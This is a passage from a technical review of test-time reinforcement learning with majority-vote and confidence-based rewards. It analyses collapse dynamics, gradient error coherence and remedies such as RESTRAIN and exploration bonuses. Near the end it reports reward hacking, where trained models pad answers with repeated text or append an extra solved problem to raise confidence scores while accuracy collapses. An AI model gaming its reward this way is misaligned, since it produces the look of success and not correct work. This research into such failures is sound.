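Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions under the majority-vote reward in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of questions were reliably right from the start, 21.6% got worse, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The share that got worse depended heavily on the starting model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which was already reliably right on 74.4% of its questions.

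The Llama model's overall MATH-500 score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. That seems possible only if many of the questions that got worse lost only part of their accuracy, so the 53.8% shouldn't be read as answers lost. But on the questions that ended up worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes held at the start of training and almost none by the last third.

### Small datasets

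Collapse also depends on the number of training questions. In 600-step runs with majority-vote rewards, He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 questions was stable, while training on 512 or more always led to proxy exploitation. Training on 32 questions moved the model about half as far from its starting point as training on 512. They conclude that a small set changes the model's behaviour locally, so test-time training on a small benchmark is a fairly safe use of the method.

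"Safe" here refers to the model's general ability, not its answers to particular questions. An extreme test used 32 questions on which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong, with more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on two other benchmarks had gone up.

The timing of collapse can be used to assess the starting model. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, nearly all responses agree with the majority and are wrong, whereas lucky hits occur when answers are scattered. Under deliberately aggressive settings, seven models collapsed between steps 14 and 195, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training with gold rewards. Measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training.

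He and colleagues also say that this measure has the advantage of needing no correct answers. That seems inconsistent with their definition, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the one that the true answer would give. Seven models are also a small sample. The measure still looks useful for choosing a model to train, as long as some labelled questions are available.

### A race between two answers

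The convergence theorem gives little information about questions on which two answers start close together. Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next, and find that this rate is high early in training and drops before test accuracy visibly declines. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate, before training starts, each answer's chance of winning.

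A question counts as locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, no other answer ever overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 locked questions.

Each answer has a logit, a score that the model converts into a probability, and the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the model samples G responses and the most frequent answer gets a fraction f of the votes. If answer a gets N votes, the update changes its logit by the step size η times

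- (N/G)(1 − f) if a is the majority answer
- −(N/G) f if it isn't.

With eight samples split 4–3–1, the three logits change by +0.25η, −0.19η and −0.06η. If the next group splits 3–4–1, the two leading answers swap changes and the gap between them returns to where it was. While they are nearly level, the gap therefore moves much as it would in a series of coin flips. Once one answer is clearly ahead, it wins most of the votes and each win widens its lead, so later unlucky samples rarely change the outcome.

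If every answer's logit could move independently, the runner-up's chance of winning would be approximately

P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > g / (σ√η))

where Z is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the two logits, and σ measures the noise that the votes add over the course of the race. The approximation becomes exact as η shrinks. A runner-up that starts level has a 50% chance, one that starts one unit of noise behind has 16%, and one that starts two units behind has about 2%. In one of Hwang and colleagues' simulated examples, with eight samples per step and η = 0.02, it wins 30% of the time.

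Because the noise scales with the square root of the step size, cutting the step size to a quarter halves the noise. In that example, the runner-up's chance of winning would fall from 30% to about 15%. Smaller steps make the answer that starts ahead more likely to win, which helps only if that answer is right.

In a real network, logits don't move independently, because the same weights produce all of them. Answers that trail far behind lose ground on most updates, and they pull down whichever leader is more closely coupled to them. Hwang and colleagues measure this coupling before training with a matrix, called a kernel, that records how far a push on one answer's logit moves the others. It shifts the formula to

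P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > (g + B) / (σ√η))

where B is the accumulated effect of the trailing answers on the gap and can have either sign, and σ now includes the noise that they add. B doesn't shrink with the step size, whereas the noise does, so with very small steps the coupling nearly determines the winner, which may be the answer that started behind. The median size of B was 0.22 units of noise for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.73 for a smaller Qwen model and 1.12 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A shift of 1.12 turns an even race into one that the favoured answer wins 87% of the time.

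### Predicting the winner before training

To test this, Hwang and colleagues gave each of the three models 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options, and trained on one question per run. Before any training, they simulated every race using the kernel measured at the start and locked in their predictions. They scored these predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

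The predictions scored between 0.117 and 0.159 in the main comparisons. A statistical model that used the initial gap, the top probability and the spread of the answers did worse by 0.057 to 0.084, even though Hwang and colleagues fitted it to the outcomes of these same runs. This is strong evidence that the start of training largely determines the winner. The probabilities were less reliable. They were overconfident for the two smaller models and underconfident for the largest, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim they are calibrated.

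The version of the law that ignores coupling did badly, matching the outcomes only if the training steps were assumed to be 12 to 40 times larger than they were. On races where the kernel indicated that the two leading answers would stay ahead of the rest, the formula with B scored only about 0.002 worse than the full simulation. The researchers finalized the code for this formula before comparing it with the outcomes, but computed its predictions only after training. In the races excluded by the kernel check, a third answer sometimes won, and only the simulation could predict that.

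The experiments cover only single-token answers, chosen from ten letters. They also leave out the drift penalty and a common limit on the size of updates. When a model reasons for thousands of tokens, many different responses lead to the same answer, and the kernel would be much harder to measure. Hwang and colleagues leave that case open, so the law doesn't yet predict what happens in the mathematics experiments by Zuo and colleagues or by He and colleagues.

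### Trusting weak majorities less

A majority label can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour a less likely one. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these errors and note that the first kind generally can't be detected without outside supervision. Their method therefore deals with sampling error, by making updates more cautious when the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best competing TTRL method in 24 of 30 settings.

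*RESTRAIN*, by Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), makes three changes to TTRL. It uses each distinct answer in turn as the label, rather than only the majority answer, and averages the resulting updates, with more weight on more frequent answers. If the top answer gets fewer than 3 of 16 votes, it sets every reward to 0 and penalizes all the responses, which pushes the model toward other answers. Finally, it gives less weight to questions on which the starting model's answers disagreed. It computes these weights once, before training, so the model's growing confidence can't inflate them.

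Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. TTRL improved at first but collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN kept improving.

| Training method | Four mathematics benchmarks | Two mainly science benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 40.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 60.6 | 51.0 |
| Gold rewards | 49.0 | 56.2 | 51.4 |

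RESTRAIN comes within half a point of gold rewards overall, but only because it does better on the science benchmarks. In mathematics, the subject of the training problems, it closes about two thirds of the gap between TTRL and gold rewards. With a different starting model, it scores 35.8 overall, compared with 30.6 for TTRL and 39.6 for gold rewards.

Going back to a single majority label, with the other two changes in place, lowered the overall score from 51.0 to 37.5, slightly below the untrained model. Doubling the penalty or raising the threshold from 3 votes to 5 also sharply reduced accuracy. Someone without labelled questions would have trouble finding good values for these settings.

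None of this helps when the model is confidently wrong. A wrong answer with 80% of the votes still gets most of the weight, and RESTRAIN treats the question as one of the more reliable ones.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, tracks changes in the majority answer. While the majority is unstable, it reduces the reward and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. Once the majority on a previously contested question stabilizes, it often skips updates on that question. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this cut the share of questions that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2%, and for the other two models it rose by 2 to 3 points.

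### Rewarding rare answers

Another response to collapse is to reward the model for varied answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards the information in minority answers, some of which are correct, and its method includes a bonus for rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how large such a bonus has to be.

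Suppose an answer with N of G votes earns a bonus of −c · log(N/G), where c sets the strength. Near collapse, a typical group that still contains any disagreement has G − 1 responses with the leading answer and one with another. The leading responses earn 1 + c · log(G/(G − 1)) each, and the odd one out earns c · log G. Subtracting gives

odd one out − leading answer = c · log(G − 1) − 1

so the bonus favours the rare answer only if c is greater than 1/log(G − 1). For groups of eight, that is about 0.51.

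The threshold is higher if the bonus is added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with one dissenter, the standard deviation of the majority-vote rewards is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the majority's pull. A bonus added afterwards isn't scaled up. Hwang and Hwang calculate that it needs to be about 2.7 times as large to keep a varied model from collapsing, and about 3 times as large to rescue one that has nearly collapsed.

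The test used 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the tracked questions had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to 2% or less in all six runs, while adding it afterward made almost no difference.

| | Untrained model | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
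| Accuracy of a single response | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| At least one of 32 responses correct | not given | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

The bonus preserved correct answers but eliminated nearly all of TTRL's gain in single-response accuracy. When a separate model picked the best of 32 responses, the untrained model did better than either trained one. On questions like these, where the initial majority is often wrong, a good selector seems more useful than training on the vote.

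Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in their model of a single question, a bonus of this kind can't correct a wrong majority. The bonus depends only on how common an answer is, so on average the updates never change which answer is more likely. Sampling noise or updates on other questions can still reverse a narrow majority, but neither specifically favours the correct answer.

Deliberately correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check by an external tool, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote before training reinforces it.

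## Majority vote as reward: how errors add up over a training batch

Training a model toward a wrong answer on one question can improve its answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model on six mathematics problems, one per run, rewarding it for confidence. The highest-reward response to each problem was usually wrong, yet the model went from wrong to right answers on two problems it had not trained on. This was a favourable test, because the model had also learned to answer those two problems correctly when trained on them directly in separate runs. But their experiment with 32 problems whose majority labels were almost all wrong supports the same conclusion.

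A vote on a single question mostly makes the leading answer more likely, so it can't account for these gains, which can be large. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) collect earlier comparisons of majority-vote and gold rewards in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In the six settings that kept training and test problems separate, majority-vote rewards produced between 55% and 100% of the gain from gold rewards, with an average of 82%. They attribute this to wrong labels mostly cancelling out when a training step combines many questions.

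### Adding up a batch

A language model uses the same parameters for every question. In each training step it answers a batch of B questions, and each question contributes a gradient gᵢ, a vector that specifies how to change the parameters to make the rewarded responses more likely. The step follows the sum:

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B

When the majority answer to a question is right, the vote and the gold reward give the same gradient. The two gradients summed over a batch therefore differ only because of questions where the majority answer is wrong.

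A question's own gradient has little effect on the model's answer to it. In a test with eight questions, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. This makes the result with six problems less surprising, since training on one problem also changes the answers to others. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

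A wrong label therefore does little harm to its own question if the rest of the batch counteracts it. Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 questions with wrong majority answers in the first batch of one training run. They estimate from the gradients that the majority-vote update still made a correct response more likely on 82% of them.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

To measure the harm done by wrong labels, Wilson et al. split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

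G_vote = (1 − shrinkage) · G_gold + sideways part

Shrinkage changes the step's size but not its direction, so it acts much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection, R, is the length of the update's component perpendicular to the gold update, divided by the length of the gold update.

On average, random errors in the reward only shrink the update. If each gold reward flips with probability ε, the average update is 1 − 2ε times the gold update, where 1 − 2ε is Youden's J for these errors. With 20% of rewards flipped, the average update has the same direction as the gold update and 60% of its length.

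Actual batches also contain noise around that average, and whether it cancels depends on how the vectors add up. If B vectors have typical length s and average pairwise alignment ρ, the length of their sum satisfies

‖sum‖² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Alignment is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. If ρ is zero, the length of the sum grows with the square root of B, as in a random walk. If ρ is positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to B, because the vectors' shared component adds up without canceling. The shift to proportional growth happens at around 1/ρ vectors.

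Error coherence, written ρ_e, is the average alignment between the sideways errors from different questions. It differs from the coincident failures of separately written programs, where the issue is whether two programs fail on the same input. Let ε now be the fraction of questions with wrong majority labels, let s_e and s_g be the typical lengths of the errors and the gold gradients, and let ρ_g be the coherence of the gold gradients. Dividing the two sums gives

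R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

In an example batch of 10,000 questions, 30% have wrong labels, gold coherence is 0.02, and every error and gold gradient has length 1. The gold gradients add up to a vector of length √(10,000 × 200.98), or about 1,418. If the 3,000 errors are incoherent, their sum has length √3,000, or about 55, and misdirection is 55/1,418, or about 0.04. If the errors are as coherent as the gold gradients, their sum has length √(3,000 × 60.98), or about 428, and misdirection is about 0.30.

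| Questions in the batch | Misdirection with incoherent errors | Misdirection with error coherence of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Larger batches can eliminate incoherent errors, however common they are, but with coherent errors, misdirection never falls below ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g), which is 0.30 here.

Without shrinkage, even a misdirection of 0.30 turns the update by only 17 degrees. Errors do serious damage only if they are more coherent than the gold signal, more common, or larger, or if they oppose it directly. Direct opposition counts as shrinkage in this split, and if shrinkage exceeds 1, training moves the model away from the gold direction.

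### Comparing the vote with gold rewards

Wilson et al. stored a compressed gradient for every response, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. The cosine between two updates is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Even gold updates from different questions don't match, because most of each gradient is specific to its question.

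They therefore split the questions into halves and measured the cosine between the vote's update on one half and the gold update on the other. Dividing this cosine by √(gold–gold cosine × vote–vote cosine) corrects for the noise. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the result is 0.360/√(0.371 × 0.352), or about 1.00. Sampling error can push the corrected value slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Noise-corrected cosine |
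|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

All five models were at the start of training. The 95% intervals all include 1, but the interval for the smaller Llama model runs from 0.92 to 1.07, so a modest difference in direction is still possible for that model.

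Error coherence was also very low. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

These comparisons exclude questions on which the sampled responses were all correct or all wrong, because the gold update for them is zero. Excluding them could make the vote look better than it is, since the vote can still reward a wrong answer when every response is wrong. When Wilson and colleagues included those questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, but the noise-corrected cosine was still 0.985. The extra questions seem to add a lot of noise but not to push the update in a consistent wrong direction.

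Wilson et al. corrupted gold rewards in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they flipped the same share by rejecting the longest correct responses and accepting the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the noise-corrected cosines for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the length rule |
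|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 31% of responses get the wrong reward, the length rule turns the average update away from the gold direction, but random flips do not. The majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses, and its average update had a cosine of 0.997 with the gold direction. These percentages are shares of responses, whereas ε in the misdirection formula is a share of questions, so they can't be used as ε directly.

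The harm a reward does depends on more than how coherent its errors are. An off-the-shelf reward model had slightly more coherent errors than the length rule, yet its cosine with gold was 0.98. This is probably because errors can be coherent along the gold direction, where they only change the size of the step.

The flipping test covers a single update, but the pattern of errors also matters over full training runs. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, an arithmetic verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. Accuracy rose and then levelled off early. When the verifier accepted such answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for one of the two models. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the model toward consistently guessing too high or too low.

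### What accumulates over a run

Wilson et al. trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold rewards on the same questions, and repeated both runs with a second seed. Each step used 256 questions, and the main runs lasted about 26 steps. Although only about a third of the majority labels were right, misdirection fell from 0.43 at the start to 0.24 at step 20, when the majority-vote update was 14 degrees from the gold update.

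The run also corrected wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. By step 20, the majority was right on 13 of these (20%), compared with about 7% from resampling alone. Of the 68 majorities that were right before training, 3 became wrong. This is good evidence that updates from some questions can correct the answers to others, though Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

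Gold rewards still did better. On all 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote training and to 0.845 with gold rewards. The accuracy of a single response rose by 0.237 with majority-vote training and by 0.262 with gold rewards. Majority-vote training achieved about 90% of the gold run's gain on single responses but only about a quarter of its gain on majority answers. Most of the benefit of majority-vote training probably came from making single responses match majorities that were already right.

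Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap at step 10, so noise within each step is unlikely to explain it. Errors might instead accumulate from one step to the next. Across nine steps, the average cosine similarity between the vote's errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk would.

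At step 20, labels from a frozen copy of the starting model did worse than labels from the current model. They were right on almost as many questions (33% versus 35%) but delivered only 63% of the gold part of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's labels. However, the current model's labels change during training, which can cause problems later.

### The same wrong answer on many questions

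*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies shared errors in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplies two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 questions, and answers with one of 100 two-digit strings. The verifier accepts the correct answer to each question and one planted wrong answer.

The experiment varies how many of the 64 questions share the same accepted wrong answer, from one (every question has its own) to all 64. The verifier always accepts 1 of the 99 wrong answers to each question, so the false-accept rate stays fixed.

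Before training, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong, averaged over questions. The exact optimum with a drift penalty would leave that share unchanged. In actual training at the default step size, the share fell to 2.5% when each question had its own accepted wrong answer, and true accuracy was 97%. When all questions had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84%.

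Shared parameters can both suppress and amplify a wrong answer. Suppose the verifier accepts it on a fraction u of questions, and the model's responses pass at rate V. On a question where the wrong answer passes, its advantage is 1 − V, which pushes its probability up. Where it fails, its advantage is −V. If the model is equally likely to give this answer on every question and the gradients line up, the average push is

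u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When the pass rate is 0.5, training suppresses a wrong answer that passes on a quarter of questions and amplifies one that passes on three quarters. The pass rate rises during training, and once it exceeds 0.75, training suppresses the second answer too. Only a wrong answer that passes on every question is never suppressed, because the pass rate cannot exceed 1.

The formula is a rough guide because a model is usually more likely to give a wrong answer on some questions than on others. The effect depends on how much of the wrong answer's probability falls on questions where that answer passes, weighted by how strongly those questions affect one another. A version that allows for this predicted the direction of other questions' effect correctly for 70% of the individual questions tested. Li and colleagues found that effects the formula leaves out were about as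 large as the one it describes.

The step size also matters a great deal. The table shows how much the share of wrong answers among accepted responses changed from its starting value of about 0.13.

| Step size | Each question has its own wrong answer | All questions have the same one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 (default) | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |

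The small rise at the default step size is within the variation between runs, so it isn't clear evidence of amplification. At a step size of 0.003, the shared wrong answer gained in all ten runs, while training still suppressed the separate wrong answers. At 0.01, training amplified both kinds. With sampled GRPO in place of exact gradients, training switched from suppression to amplification when about 27% of questions had the same accepted wrong answer.

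To check that shared parameters were responsible, Li et al. gave each question its own copy of the transformer. The number of questions with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the separate copies reached 96% accuracy.

A drift penalty can interfere with the suppression of wrong answers. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, a strong penalty kept the share of wrong answers at its starting value, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

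### Two patches that remove equally many errors

The same experiment gives a practical reason to look at the pattern of a verifier's errors. In another version, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on each question, one shared by all questions and one specific to that question. Li and colleagues compared a patch that made the verifier reject the shared answer with a patch that made it reject all the specific ones. Each removed 64 false accepts, so an audit that only counted errors would rate the patches equally.

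At the default step size, accuracy reached 99% after the first patch and 91% after the second. At a step size of 0.003, the gap averaged 38 points, and the first patch did better in nine of ten runs. The measured reward was at least 0.97 in every case, so it did not show when accuracy was low.

Shared parameters explain only part of the gap. A control model with separate parameters for each question still had a gap of 6 points, because the starting model was not equally likely to give the two kinds of wrong answer. If the two effects add, sharing accounts for about 32 of the 38 points at the larger step size. At the default step size, it accounts for only about 2 of the 8 points, and those 2 could be due to chance.

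All of these errors came from a fixed verifier and a tiny model that the researchers trained to make them. With majority vote, the accepted answers can change during training. If a model starts to answer "0" on many questions, "0" becomes the majority answer on more of them and is rewarded there too. A shared mistake could therefore spread even if it is accepted on few questions at first, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

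### Why long runs still collapse

Wilson et al. found that vote and gold updates match closely over the first 20 steps of training, while the collapses that He et al. observed on large datasets often took hundreds of steps. Both results can be true, but the measurements by Wilson et al. don't explain the change from close agreement to collapse.

Simple accumulation of errors is probably not enough to cause a collapse. With an average cosine of 0.03 between steps, the errors would start to add up in proportion to the number of steps after about 1/0.03, or 33, steps. But the gold gradients had a cosine of 0.40 and would add up faster. If all the measured values stayed the same, the ratio of accumulated error to accumulated gold signal would level off below one fifth. For a collapse to occur, the gold signal must weaken later in training, or the errors must become larger or more coherent.

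The gold signal could weaken because once the model settles on an answer to a question, right or wrong, that question stops contributing to updates. The remaining updates would then come from questions on which the model is still undecided, where its majority answer is probably wrong more often. This is an inference, and the early trend was the opposite, with misdirection falling over the first 20 steps. None of these studies measured error coherence in a language model during a collapse.

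Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism by which errors could become coherent. In this model, each of N training questions has two possible answers, and zᵢ is the log-odds between them on question i. All the questions share one parameter, with coupling strength λ. If F(z) is the average push that the vote gives toward the leading answer, then

change in zᵢ per step = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · (average of F over all questions)

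where η is the step size. The first term makes the model surer of its own preferred answer to each question. The second moves every question toward the same answer. If half the questions favour each answer, the second term starts at zero, but a small chance imbalance can grow while the model is undecided. Once the probability of the leading answer passes about 79%, in the version with three samples per question, the question resists the shared push.

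Adding questions slows the first term but not the second, so the imbalance has more time to grow. In one set of simulations, when there were more than about 536 questions, agreement rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the model gave the same answer to every question. This threshold depends on the chosen coupling, so its closeness to the 512 questions at which He and colleagues saw collapse is not evidence for the theory.

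The number of questions in the dataset and the number in each batch have different effects. A larger batch averages out incoherent errors but not the shared push. In Ding's simulations, making the batch 16 times larger raised the collapse threshold by a factor of only 2.2.

He et al. revisited 32 questions hundreds of times during training without a general collapse. Ding's model also fits this stability better than Wilson et al.'s suggestion that errors accumulate when training revisits the same questions. In this model, the answers to a small set of questions become fixed before the shared push has time to grow.

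Wang and colleagues trained a small model on AIME 2025 problems, where almost all its majority labels were wrong. Agreement among its answers to those problems approached 100%, while its accuracy on them fell to zero. This is compatible with He et al.'s finding of gains from wrong labels, because those gains were on problems not used for training.

Ding also trained a small transformer to compare the sums of two groups of digits. The ordinary network collapsed more often with larger training sets. A version designed to cancel the shared push never collapsed, and restoring the push brought the collapses back. These results support the mechanism, but predictions made before training were unreliable. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding didn't test pretrained language models.

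A bonus for keeping answers balanced across the batch prevented collapse and preserved accuracy in Ding's simulations. In the transformer, it stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

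## The model's own confidence as reward

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A confidence reward turns these probabilities into a score for the whole response. It can score code as easily as a numerical answer because, unlike a majority vote, it doesn't need final answers that a program can extract and compare.

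He et al. point out that all such rewards rely on the assumption that higher confidence correlates with correctness. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the assumption has to hold among the responses to each question. The equivalent of a false accept here is a wrong response that scores higher than the correct ones in its group.

### Four formulas

Let pₜ be the model's probabilities at position t, yₜ the token it writes there, and T the number of tokens in the response.

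| Reward | Formula | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T) | RLSC |
| Sequence log-probability | average over t of log pₜ(yₜ) | EM-RL |
| Token entropy | −(average over t of H(pₜ)) | EM-RL, RENT |
| Self-certainty | average over t of KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Intuitor |

Sequence probability is the chance that the model would write exactly a given response. Average log-probability is the mean of the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens, so it measures how likely the typical token was. Papers often call this average "trajectory-level entropy".

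Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens v. It is zero when one token has all the probability. Self-certainty measures how far the model is from the uniform distribution U, in which all |V| tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely:

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/|V|) · Σ log(|V| · p(v))

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor and called the general approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF). Another variant, probability disparity, rewards a large gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

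### How wrong answers score well

Sequence probability favours short responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred tokens at 0.98 each have 0.13. The shorter response scores higher even though the model gave each of its tokens a lower probability.

Averaging the logarithms reverses that result, but adding easily predicted tokens can raise the average. Suppose a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5. If the model then repeats a phrase for 300 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average entropy falls to (50 + 3)/400, or about 0.13. The reward rises from −0.5 to −0.13, even though the answer hasn't changed. Repeated tokens have low entropy because, after writing a phrase several times, a model assigns a probability near 1 to its continuation.

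Self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. In a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08. The probabilities 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.42, although the model is almost evenly split between two tokens. Measured by entropy, the model is more confident in the first case.

Confidence in a response also differs from confidence in its answer. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through 60 different derivations, each with probability 1%, and a wrong answer through four stock derivations, each with probability 10%. The correct answer wins a majority vote by 60 to 40. If the reward is instead the response's total log-probability and β is 1, the exact optimum squares each response's probability before rescaling. The correct answer's share drops to 0.006/0.046, or 13%.

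### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems using GRPO, with self-certainty instead of correctness as the reward. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B in percent. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the last two columns are code benchmarks.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
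| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Gold | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty as the reward came close to training with gold rewards in mathematics and did better on code, which was not in the training data. The smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but much of that gain came from learning to respond properly, since before training it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

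The entropy reward of RENT and EM-RL also did well at first. In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), it raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.4% to 80.2%, while gold rewards raised it to 82.6%. However, Zhao and colleagues found that entropy minimization led to catastrophic collapse in their setup, while self-certainty remained stable.

One experiment measured self-certainty with either a frozen copy of the starting model or a live scorer, the current policy itself. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned around step 100 to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The added problem was padding, like repetition, but looked more legitimate. This did not happen with the live scorer. Freezing a verifier therefore isn't always safer, though longer runs with live scorers have failed in other ways.

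### Five rewards compared

He and colleagues repeated their DAPO-17k experiment with each of the four confidence rewards and compared them with majority vote, tuning the settings separately for each reward. The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual degradation.** Self-certainty and majority vote declined slowest and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- **Length collapse.** Sequence probability made responses shorter and shorter.
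- **Repetition collapse.** Token entropy and sequence log-probability led the model to pad its responses with repeated text.

He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would reduce the length problem. But their sequence log-probability reward already averages them, and it ended in repetition, so averaging seems to replace the length problem with repetition.

Raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 delayed collapse for every confidence reward except self-certainty, which did worse. Drawing 16 or more responses per question sped up collapse, again except with self-certainty. Self-certainty was stable under nearly all settings but improved the model less.

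That ranking may not hold for other tasks. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. With gold rewards from test cases, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 15.4% at step 100. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy peaked higher, at 16.6% around step 30, and then declined. Self-certainty led to the worst decline of the four rewards in the main comparison, with accuracy falling to 9.3% by step 200.

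In the main runs, average response length fell from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or less by step 100, compared with 5,300 under gold rewards. In some other runs with the entropy, log-probability and disparity rewards, responses grew to about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. Both short and long responses can score highly because the score is an average over tokens.

Jin and colleagues also tested confidence rewards as a warm-up for gold rewards. After 50 steps of training on self-certainty, 40 steps with gold rewards brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as training with gold rewards from scratch. After 105 steps on self-certainty, 40 steps with gold rewards brought it to only 12.0%. A short warm-up could reduce the number of test cases needed, but it didn't produce a better model.

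### Random rewards as a control

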